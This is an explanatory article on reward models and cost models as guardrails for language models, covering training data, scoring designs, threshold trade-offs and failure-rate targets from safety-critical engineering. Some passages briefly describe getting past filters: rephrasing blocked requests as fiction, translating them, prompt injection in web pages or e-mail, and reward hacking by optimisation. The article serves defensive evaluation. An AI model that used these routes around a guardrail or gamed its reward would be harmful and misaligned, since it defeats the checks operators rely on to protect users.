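# Reward models as guardrails for language models: robustness to adversarial and unusual inputs

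## Reward models, guardrails and the two kinds of difficult input

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first used reward models for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects human comparisons of answers, fits a reward model to them, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model scores answers in place of human judges, who could not read every answer that training produces.

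*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers also use reward models at inference time, while the language model is answering real users, to estimate how well an answer keeps to the behaviour they want. A reward model becomes a guardrail when the operator uses that estimate to decide whether to send the answer. Its developers trained it for a different task, ranking answers to the same prompt, and how well it works as a guardrail depends a good deal on its training data.

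### How people's comparisons become training data

Preference data show which of two answers to the same prompt a person, or a model standing in for one, preferred. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find them easier than scoring each answer, and give more reliable judgements, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory.

To build NVIDIA's public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations and had two different language models, from a pool of 17, answer each one. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair on a six-step scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", with no midpoint, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators could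 instead mark a pair as having no valid answer, and the team dropped every pair that any annotator had marked this way. For each remaining pair, the team kept the three judgements that agreed best, discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. This left 40,476 pairs. When training reward models, the team left out pairs whose average rounded to zero, a tie.

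Before annotation began, the team filtered out prompts and answers that looked unsafe. This is sensible for a dataset about helpfulness, but a reward model trained only on that dataset gets almost no examples of the material a guardrail has to catch.

The judgements themselves are noisy. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though they credit this partly to the cleaning, which had removed the worst disagreements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether users like answers that draw on stored facts about them, found less consistency. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is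 small and the question unusually personal, so the 68% may not apply to other preference data. But it suggests that some of the human labels a reward model fails to match may be close to random.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the "chosen" answer in a pair is only better than the alternative shown, so both answers may be wrong. By the same logic, both may be harmful, and the data will still record one as the winner. Lambert also lists biases of human judges that pass easily from the data into the model, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, and answers that agree with them.

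### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as *e* raised to a score *r* gives the usual form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

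The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people would prefer A about 82% of the time.

To build the scorer, Lambert explains, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. They then adjust the whole so as to reduce the average, over all pairs in the data, of this loss:

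Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the example, the loss is −log 0.82, about 0.20, if the annotator chose A, and −log 0.18, about 1.70, if the annotator chose B. Two equal scores would give a loss of 0.69. Training on a pair raises the score of the chosen response relative to the other. This change grows with the probability the model gave the rejected response, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. A mistaken label on an easy pair therefore changes the scores more than a correct one.

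The formula depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, so a preference score has no fixed zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore describes a reward model as a proxy that developers should judge by its accuracy on pairs held back from training, its calibration (whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right) and the behaviour that results from using it.

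A single score per answer also cannot represent every pattern of preference. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because they weigh accuracy in one pair and tone in another, no three scores can match these preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) makes this objection and proposes a more general model. The problem probably matters less for a guardrail, since the operator needs to know whether an answer is acceptable more than how all the answers rank.

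### Guardrails and their two errors

A guardrail is a component outside the language model that allows, blocks, replaces or steers the model's inputs or outputs during use. *Foundation Models as Guardrails*, by Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, contrasts guardrails with training methods such as RLHF, which change the language model itself. An operator can update or swap a guardrail without retraining the language model.

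A guardrail can err by letting a harmful item through (a false accept) or by blocking a harmless one (a false reject). *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical paper, formalizes this distinction. Its guard is a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 to block or 0 to pass. The guard is "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output that the language model can produce, "permissive" if it passes every permitted one, and "exact" if it does both. In the terms used here, a sound guard makes no false accepts and a permissive guard makes no false rejects. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive, so a vendor who quotes only one error rate gives the buyer very little information.

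*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested Jev, a guardrail that scores prompts for harmfulness, on two public test sets. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones worded to resemble them. Without the guardrail, the language model answered 349 of 520 AdvBench prompts and 178 of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts. With Jev's blocking threshold set at a score of 0.50, the model answered 2 AdvBench prompts and 15 unsafe XSTest prompts. Jev also blocked 24 safe XSTest prompts.

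Jev blocked 517 of the AdvBench prompts and 181 of the unsafe XSTest prompts, and passed the other 3 and 19. The language model refused 5 of those 22 itself, so there were somewhat fewer harmful answers than false accepts by Jev. An assessor comparing two products should find out whether the published figures count the guardrail's errors or those of the whole system. A guardrail's error rate also depends on the inputs. At the same threshold, Jev passed 0.6% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 9.5% of those in XSTest.

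### Four models that go by one name

Researchers in this field use the term "reward model" loosely. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists moderation at inference time among the uses of reward models and cites Llama Guard for this use, but Nguyen and colleagues describe Llama Guard, a family of Meta models, as classifiers. Readers of test results need to distinguish four kinds of model.

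The preference reward model, the kind described so far, is trained on records of which answer people liked better overall or found more helpful. The more helpful answer can also be the more harmful one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for guidance on becoming a murderer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal consequences, while the other is complete and well organised. Annotators should prefer the complete answer if asked only about helpfulness, and the refusal if asked about harm.

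Dai and colleagues' remedy was to collect the two judgements separately and train a second model, the cost model, on harm. Annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and then said which of two answers was the more harmful. The loss has a Bradley–Terry term for the comparison and a further term for each label:

Loss = −log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s(worse) · C(worse)) − log σ(s(better) · C(better))

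Here C is the cost, and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The label terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, as if each answer were compared with an imaginary one whose cost is zero. A cost of 2 then corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 that the answer is harmful.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes this design because the comparison term forces one answer to have a higher cost even when both are harmless. It also argues that *k* answers to a prompt give k(k−1)/2 comparisons but only *k* labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels. As an example, it shows a harmless answer that the earlier cost model scored at 0.80, on the unsafe side of zero. The objection has some merit, but less than the count implies. Two harmless answers can have different costs that are both below zero, and the loss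 as Dai and colleagues wrote it includes both answers' labels for every pair, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons.

A narrower approach is to train a reward model to estimate the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) did this for Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They wrote 23 short rules, such as one against making threatening statements. Participants saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then recorded whether it had. The team trained the rule model on these judgements, alongside ordinary preference reward models, and used both to choose among candidate answers. Raters did not always agree on whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and the team warned that its list of rules would need substantial expansion before real-world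 use.

The fourth kind is the safety classifier, a guardrail model trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe, not on comparisons. Product categories seldom show which kind a buyer is getting. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, groups content filters by how they are built, into safeguard language models, programmable guardrails for language models, and machine-learning guardrails that use no language model. These groups don't show what data a filter was trained on.

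| Model | What it learns from | What its number means | Built-in boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | Which of two answers people preferred | Standing relative to other answers to the same prompt | None |
| Cost model | Which of two answers is more harmful, plus safe/unsafe labels | Degree of harm | Zero |
| Reward model for a single rule | Judgements of whether a conversation broke a stated rule | Estimated probability of a breach | Probability scale; the operator picks the cut-off |
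| Safety classifier | Examples labelled safe or unsafe | Estimated probability or severity of harm | Set by the labels; the operator may move it |

Many deployed guardrails are safety classifiers, including several of the commercial products that Nguyen and colleagues survey, so evidence about preference reward models applies to them only in part, and vice versa. All four are built by adapting a language model with a limited number of human judgements, and they plausibly share the weaknesses that come from this. Accuracy at ranking pairs of answers does not carry over to use as a guardrail, because a preference reward model can rank two harmful answers correctly and still score both above the operator's threshold.

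### Unusual inputs and adversarial inputs

These models all work best on inputs like those in their training data. An unusual input, which the technical literature calls out-of-distribution, differs from the training data but wasn't chosen to cause an error. LeVine and colleagues describe such inputs as lying far from the training set or in parts of it with few examples. For a natural case, they translated English prompts and answers into French, Spanish and German. Similarly, a customer might write in French to a service whose reward model was trained on English text.

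An adversarial input is one that a person or automated process chose or built because it makes the guardrail err. For example, a user whose request the guardrail has blocked may rewrite it as a scene from a novel, then keep rewording it until a version gets through.

Whether an input is unusual or adversarial depends on how it came to be sent, so the same wording can be either. The French message becomes adversarial if its sender translated a harmful request because they had noticed that the filter is weaker in French. For unusual inputs, an operator can estimate the rate of failures by multiplying how often each sort of input turns up by how often the guardrail gets it wrong. This doesn't work for adversarial inputs, because the adversary chooses how often each sort turns up. If a guardrail wrongly passes one in 10,000 phrasings of a harmful request, someone who tries a single phrasing will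 almost certainly fail, but a program that tries 50,000 can expect about five successes and can then reuse them.

Bukharin and colleagues define a successful attack on a reward model as a pair of answers that the model ranks in the opposite order to a "gold" judgement, which stands for human values. The equivalent for a guardrail is a harmful item that scores on the allowed side of the threshold, or a harmless one that scores on the blocked side. The researchers' search looks for answers that are both poor and far from the training data. Adversarial and unusual inputs therefore overlap in practice, and an attacker would look first where the training data is sparse.

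A guardrail faces adversarial pressure from three sources, one of which is the user. Glaese and colleagues measured the effect of this pressure on the chatbot Sparrow under controlled conditions. Even after being trained to follow its rules, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which participants tried to make it do so. This figure is for a chatbot rather than a separate guardrail, but it gives some idea of how often people can succeed through ordinary conversation.

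Adversarial input can also come from text planted in material the model is given. An assistant that summarises web pages or e-mail reads text that its user didn't write, and whoever wrote it can include instructions for the assistant or wording meant to mislead the filter. Nguyen and colleagues list this technique, prompt injection, among the common threats to guardrails. The user may be innocent, so a guardrail that checks only the user's message will miss the planted text.

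The third source of adversarial pressure involves no ill will. Any system that searches for high scores will tend to find the reward model's mistakes, because overrating an answer raises its score. This happens when a developer trains a language model to raise its reward, and it can happen in live use when an operator generates many answers and returns the one with the highest score. Researchers call the result reward hacking, where scores climb while the answers get no better or get worse.

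### The work ahead for a builder or assessor

Anyone building or evaluating such a guardrail should first establish which of the four kinds of model it is and where in the system it acts. They should then decide what rates of false accepts and false rejects are tolerable, and choose a threshold to match. They need to test the guardrail on unusual inputs, in the proportions expected in real use, and on inputs designed to defeat it, then retrain it on the failures and run a new round of tests. Some errors will remain, so they also need to decide in advance what the rest of the system does when one gets through.

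## Where a reward model acts in a deployed system

A reward model needs text to score, so it can act only once the language model has written some. An operator can have it score one finished answer, compare several finished answers, or score the text while the language model is still writing. The choice affects how long the user waits and which mistakes the guardrail can make.

An assessor should first check that the reward model runs in the live system. For example, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models. It used the reward models during training, to pick good answers to train on and to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Someone who downloads Llama 2 gets a language model shaped by those scores, but no component that checks its answers.

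### Choosing among finished answers

In reranking, the language model writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the operator returns the answer with the highest score. With N answers, this is called best-of-N sampling. It needs no change to the language model, but the operator has to generate N answers to deliver one, and the user sees nothing until the reward model has scored them all.

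An early example is DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues reranked its answers with both its preference and rule reward models, and the complete system had the 8% violation rate mentioned earlier. DeepMind (2022) reports that its original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often as Sparrow when participants tried to trick it, which implies a rate of about 24%. But Sparrow had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reranking.

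GopherCite, another DeepMind system from the same year, gives a better measurement of reranking alone. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which answers factual questions and backs each answer with a quotation from a web page. A language model with 280 billion parameters wrote up to 64 answers, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked one, so writing the candidates took far more compute than scoring them. The team trained the reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers that human raters had compared.

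Paid raters tested the system by checking whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. One version of the language model had learned only by imitating answers that raters had marked as good. On 115 questions from Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions, this version's first answer passed both checks 50% of the time, and the best of 64 answers passed 80% of the time. On 121 questions from ELI5, a set that asks for longer explanations, using the best of 64 answers instead of the first raised the pass rate from 36% to 58%.

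The gains from training against a reward model and from reranking with it are not simply additive. Menick and colleagues also used the same reward model to train a version with reinforcement learning. On Natural Questions its first answers were better, at 61%, but the best of 64 reached only 75%, compared with 80% without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, which leaves less variety for reranking to choose from. The five-point gap is within the margin of error, though, and on ELI5 the reinforcement-learning version did better, with 67% from 16 candidates.

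Reranking always returns one of the candidates, so if all of them are harmful, the user receives a harmful answer, however low its score. Reranking can't block a harmless request outright, but it can replace a good answer with a worse one that the reward model overrates. This risk grows with the number of candidates, N.

### Declining to answer when the best score is too low

The obvious remedy is to set a minimum score. GopherCite replied "I don't know" when its chosen answer scored below a fixed threshold. With a higher threshold, it attempted fewer questions and got a larger share of them right. When it attempted 70% of the questions, the share of attempted answers that passed both checks rose from 80% to just over 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to just over 80% on ELI5.

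These percentages describe only the answers that users saw. Converting them to counts per 100 questions also shows what the threshold held back:

| Questions and policy | Good answers sent | Bad answers sent | Good answers withheld | Bad answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answer everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, answer 70% | 63 | 7 | 17 | 13 |
| ELI5, answer everything | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
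| ELI5, answer 70% | 56 | 14 | 11 | 19 |

On Natural Questions, the threshold withheld about two-thirds of the bad answers and about a fifth of the good ones. That may be a good trade-off for a question-answering service, where an unnecessary "I don't know" does the user little harm. It would be a poor result for a guardrail against dangerous content, since about a third of the bad answers got through. The test sets were small, so these figures are rough.

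One threshold worked for every question, even though preference scores have no fixed zero. Menick and colleagues also trained their reward model to predict whether each individual answer passed the two checks. This may have helped put answers to different questions on a common scale, much as safe/unsafe labels do for a cost model.

A threshold can't catch errors that the score doesn't reflect. GopherCite's reward model saw the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the page, because the designers wanted it to have the same information as the human raters. A quotation from a page about a fictional world can therefore "support" a false answer, which may then score too high to be refused. Menick and colleagues found no improvement in truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, even though raters often judged the answers plausible and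 supported.

### Filtering with one model and ranking with another

GopherCite used one reward model both to pick the best answer and to decide whether to send it. An operator concerned about harm can separate the two decisions, using a cost model to score harm and a preference reward model to score helpfulness.

One way to combine them is to discard every candidate whose cost is above a limit and return the most helpful of the rest. Another is to merge the two numbers into a single score, *r* − λ*c*, where *r* is the reward, *c* is the cost and λ is a weight that sets how much harm counts against an answer. Suppose a positive cost means an answer is harmful, and answer A has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, while answer B has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. A filter with its limit at zero removes A and returns B. B also has the higher weighted score when λ is 1, by 4 to 3. But if A's reward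 were 7, A would win by 5 to 4, because a high enough reward can outweigh the cost of a harmful answer under a weighted score.

Operators have often set λ by trial and error. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate it from a limit on the average cost of the system's answers. They have the language model write several answers to each of a small set of prompts, and score every answer for reward and cost. For any λ, they can then estimate the average cost of the answers that the weighted score would favour. A larger λ never raises this average, so a simple search finds the value at which it meets the limit. If the average is within the limit with no penalty, λ is zero.

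Chittepu and colleagues report that, of the methods they tried that leave the language model unchanged, best-of-N with this weighted score best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness. Its results came close to those of methods that retrain the model. But the safety constraint applies to the average cost, not to each answer. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero and the system meets a budget of zero. This is a major weakness in a guardrail that has to stop rare but serious harm. The researchers also warn that λ may be wrong if the prompts used to set it differ from those the system receives in use.

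Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, compared a weighted score with a rule that works almost exactly like a filter. The rule gave every answer over a cost budget the same large penalty and ranked the rest by helpfulness. They tested both on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, using Alpaca-7B, a language model without safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which has had such training. The percentages are the share of answers that stayed within the budget:

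| Language model and number of candidates | Weighted score | Filter, then rank |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, best of 200 | 54% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B, best of 500 | 52% | 66% |
| Beaver-7B-v3, best of 200 | 86% | 98% |

The filtered answers also had higher average helpfulness scores in all three cases. Ji and colleagues explain that the weighted score favoured lower costs even among answers that were already safe, which made the selected answers less helpful. The comparison somewhat favours the filter, because it selected answers using the same budget that the team then used to measure safety.

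This filter should return an answer over the budget only if every candidate is over it. About 34% of prompts appear to have had no acceptable answer among 500 candidates. Alpaca's ordinary answers were within the budget 29% of the time, and if each candidate independently had that chance, only about 3% of prompts would have no acceptable answer among 10 candidates. For the 34% of prompts, Alpaca almost never wrote an acceptable answer, so more sampling would have helped little. It would also have been slow, since the average time per prompt had already risen from 1.1 seconds to 145. An operator using this design therefore needs a fallback, such as a fixed refusal, for when no candidate passes.

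### Steering while the language model is writing

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. In reward-guided decoding, the operator uses a reward model to change these probabilities as the answer takes shape. Chittepu and colleagues give the general form:

adjusted score = log p(next token) + w · r(prompt, answer so far including that token)

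Here p is the language model's probability, r is the reward model's score and w sets how much the score counts. The operator then converts the adjusted scores back into probabilities. For example, suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the reward model scores the resulting texts at 1 and 2, respectively. With w set to 1, the second token's probability rises from 40% to about 64%.

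Steering can redirect an answer before it becomes harmful, so the user may get a useful reply where a filter would have produced a refusal. But it uses the reward model much more often. If the system considers 20 candidates for each token, the reward model has to score 2,000 candidates for a 100-token answer, whereas a filter needs only one score for the finished answer.

Steering also uses the reward model in a way its training did not prepare it for. Preference data normally consist of finished answers, so half an answer is an unusual input, and steering produces such inputs at nearly every step. An opening like "Scammers usually begin by" could lead to a warning or to instructions, and an opening that sounds like a refusal can be followed by everything the user asked for. The operator needs a forecast of how the finished answer would score, across all the ways the text might continue,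 but there are far too many continuations to calculate this exactly.

This is why the method for setting λ is better justified for whole answers than for token-by-token steering. Its mathematics describes how often each complete answer should appear. Chittepu and colleagues say that the link to the cost budget applies directly to methods such as best-of-N, but they call the token-by-token version a heuristic. Even best-of-N only approximates the ideal mix of answers when N is limited. With token-by-token steering, the operator has no assurance that the average cost will meet the budget.

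Ji and colleagues' tests show that steering can make a model's answers safer but far less helpful. They adapted ARGS, an earlier method that scores candidate tokens one at a time, to use the cost model. The share of Alpaca's answers within the safety budget rose from 29% to 82%, but the average helpfulness score fell from 6.15 to 0.19. Most answers were very short, which kept their total cost down, and the examples the team printed are barely grammatical. With Beaver, 98% of answers were within the budget and the helpfulness score was 0.01. On safety rate alone, this version of ARGS would rank above every other method in the comparison except the team's own. Part of the problem was probably that it had no helpfulness score to offset the cost score. When the team added one, Alpaca's helpfulness score rose only to 3.21 and its safety rate fell to 76%.

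### InferenceGuard and the limits of its guarantee

Ji and colleagues' method, InferenceGuard, handles unfinished answers by scoring blocks of 32 tokens instead of single tokens. It can also use a second model trained to predict how a partial answer will turn out.

Each answer starts with a safety budget of 10, and InferenceGuard subtracts costs from it as the text grows:

budget left = (previous budget − cost of the new text) / γ

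The constant γ was 0.999 in the experiments, so the formula is close to plain subtraction. At each stage the language model writes 128 possible next blocks. InferenceGuard heavily penalizes any that use up the budget, ranks the others by helpfulness, and continues from the best quarter. If every block fails, it tries again, ruling out at each position the tokens that the failed blocks used there.

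The researchers had the language model write five complete answers to each training prompt, then scored them. They used these answers to train the forecasting model, which they call a critic, to predict from any point in an answer whether any budget would be left at the end and how helpful the finished answer would be. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the critic therefore learns from partial answers whose endings are known. Its forecasts still depend on the prompts and the language model used in training, so an unusual prompt could mislead it too.

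| | Ordinary answers | InferenceGuard | InferenceGuard with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, within budget | 29.5% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| Alpaca-7B, seconds per answer | 1.1 | 65 | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3, within budget | 75.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Beaver-7B-v3, seconds per answer | 1.2 | 39 | 39 |

Most of the gain came without the critic. Ordinary block-by-block search with the same kind of penalty kept only 59% of Alpaca's answers within the budget. Ji and colleagues say this search does not take its previous mistakes into account. InferenceGuard makes a second attempt that avoids the tokens that have just failed, and the ordinary search does not. The waiting times were measured on NVIDIA V100 chips, which were already old at the time, and would be too long for most chat services.

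The safety figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. An answer counted as safe if its total cost was no more than 10, according to a cost model from Dai and colleagues' project. InferenceGuard steered generation with the same kind of cost model, so a harmful answer that the cost model scored too low would pass during generation and then count as safe in the results. The 100% for Beaver shows that the search was very good at satisfying the cost model, but not that people would find all the answers harmless. GopherCite's results are more informative about human judgment because human raters judged its answers.

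The title's "almost surely safe" refers to a theorem. If going over the budget carries an infinite penalty, any way of writing answers that has a finite average penalty has zero chance of going over. The theorem applies to the best possible way of writing answers, and only if one with a finite average penalty exists. A search through 128 blocks at a time may not find it, and 9% of Alpaca's answers still went over the budget.

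The argument also assumes that costs are never negative, so an answer's remaining budget can't grow. But Dai and colleagues designed their cost model to give harmless answers negative costs, and the average costs that Ji and colleagues report for InferenceGuard are below zero. Unless the software treats negative costs as zero, a harmless passage could offset a harmful one later in the same answer. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaking, in which users write prompts to get around a model's safety training, to future work. They tested a fixed set of harmful and borderline prompts, so their results don't show how well the guardrail works against users who adapt to it.

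Scoring finished answers is the safer starting point because the reward model was trained on that kind of text. An operator who needs to steer the model during generation can still score the finished answer before sending it.

| Design | What the reward model scores | When it acts | What happens on a low score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | Several finished answers | After the last one is complete | Another candidate wins; if all score low, the user still gets the best of them | Can't refuse |
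| Reranking with a minimum score | Several finished answers | After the last one is complete | The system declines to answer | Withholds good answers along with bad ones |
| Weighted score | Several finished answers, for helpfulness and harm | After the last one is complete | The answer loses rank but can still win | Helpfulness can outweigh harm |
| Filter, then rank | Several finished answers, for harm and then helpfulness | After the last one is complete | The system discards the candidate; it needs a fallback if none is left | Some prompts yield no acceptable candidate |
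| Token-by-token steering | The unfinished answer with each candidate token added | At every token | The token becomes less likely | Scores on partial answers are unreliable; text quality can collapse |
| Block-by-block steering with a budget (InferenceGuard) | Blocks of 32 tokens and the costs so far | After every block | The search drops the block and may try again | Slow; depends on the cost model's accuracy |

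## How rarely a guardrail may fail, and how other safety-critical fields prove it

Every design described so far lets some harmful answers through, so before choosing a threshold, an operator has to decide how many it can accept. That number depends on how much harm one such answer can do and how often people ask for one.

### From harm and exposure to a permitted miss rate

If a service handles 10 million requests a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, its guardrail faces 10,000 harmful requests a day. If the guardrail misses 1% of them, 100 get through each day, or 36,500 a year, although a vendor could truthfully call the product 99% effective.

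Running the calculation backwards gives a requirement:

permitted miss rate = tolerated misses ÷ harmful requests in the same period

About 300,000 harmful requests arrive in a month, so an operator that can tolerate one miss a month needs a miss rate of 1 in 300,000. Operators should repeat the calculation for each type of harm. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 daily requests are for help with a weapon that could kill many people, and the operator will accept one miss in a century. The permitted rate is then 1 in 365,000, about as strict as the overall target even though these requests are a thousand times rarer.

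These figures are rough. Operators seldom know what share of requests is harmful, and some misses do no damage because the language model refuses the request anyway. The rate of false rejections also needs a limit. A guardrail that blocked 1% of the harmless requests in this example would turn away almost 100,000 a day.

A miss rate per request also understates what a persistent person can achieve. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

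chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt to get past a guardrail has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 300. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the same calculation for the chance that a program fails at least once over many inputs. It assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. The 63% is therefore too high for someone who keeps sending the same text to a fixed filter, and too low for someone who learns from each refusal.

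The same 100 daily misses can therefore give each person a very different chance of success, depending on how many attempts they make. If 10,000 people make one attempt each, about 100 of them succeed. If 100 people make 100 attempts each, about 63 of them succeed at least once. To limit someone who makes 100 attempts to a 1% chance of success, the operator needs a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000 per attempt.

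*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* calculates a minimum expected loss from adversaries. Suppose each use has probability α of coming from an adversary, who then gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each such output causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ. In the paper's example, α is 1 in 1,000 and σ is 1%, so at 10 million uses a day the expected loss is at least 100λ a day. Even extremely high accuracy on ordinary traffic doesn't change this figure, because σ depends only on what adversaries send.

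### Targets in aviation and industrial control

Civil aviation sets failure rates by the severity of the outcome. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the scale for large passenger aircraft in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
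| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from dividing up the target accident rate for all of an aircraft's systems together, which the International Federation of Airworthiness gives as less than one per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once per billion hours. A guardrail's operator can use the same method, deciding how much total harm to tolerate and dividing it among the ways the system can fail.

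The FAA says that meeting its numerical targets provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies. It also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions, however rare the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. By that standard, a reward model could not be the only barrier against a catastrophic answer, even with an excellent test score.

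According to the circular, exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because engineers can't list every state it could be in. Manufacturers may then rely on development assurance, in which they write down the requirements, check that these are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The worse the potential outcome, the more rigorous this work should be. Nobody has measured the failure rate of aircraft software down to one in a billion, so much of the confidence in it comes from how engineers built it.

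IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers choose a level according to how much the system has to reduce the risk. The standard has one scale for systems that have to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve, and another for systems in frequent or continuous use:

| Level | Rarely used: probability of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
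|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The guardrail in the example faces 10,000 harmful requests a day, so the second scale applies. At a 1% miss rate, it misses 100 requests a day, or about four an hour, which is roughly 400,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. On the first scale, the same miss rate would fall at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Most harmful answers do far less damage than an industrial accident, so a guardrail may not need a SIL at all, but a vendor that claims one should say which scale it means.

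For software, IEC 61508 works much like the aviation rules. A higher level requires more demanding design and checking methods, but under the standard, using them doesn't count as measuring the failure rate.

### How many tests a target needs

Testing can still support modest targets. Suppose testers pick *n* harmful requests at random from those the guardrail will face, and it blocks them all. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. Once this falls below 5%, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, give the general formula, written here in terms of *p*:

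n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Here C is the confidence level. At 95% the top of the fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the bottom is close to −*p*, so the number of failure-free tests is about 3/*p*.

| Miss rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 300,000 | about 900,000 |

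A single miss raises the number of test prompts needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below p to about 4.7/p. Jev missed 3 of the 520 AdvBench prompts, so at 95% confidence its true miss rate could be as high as about 1.5%. This limit applies only to prompts like those in AdvBench.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used these methods to work out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a manufacturer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of their study, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, less than half a percent of it.

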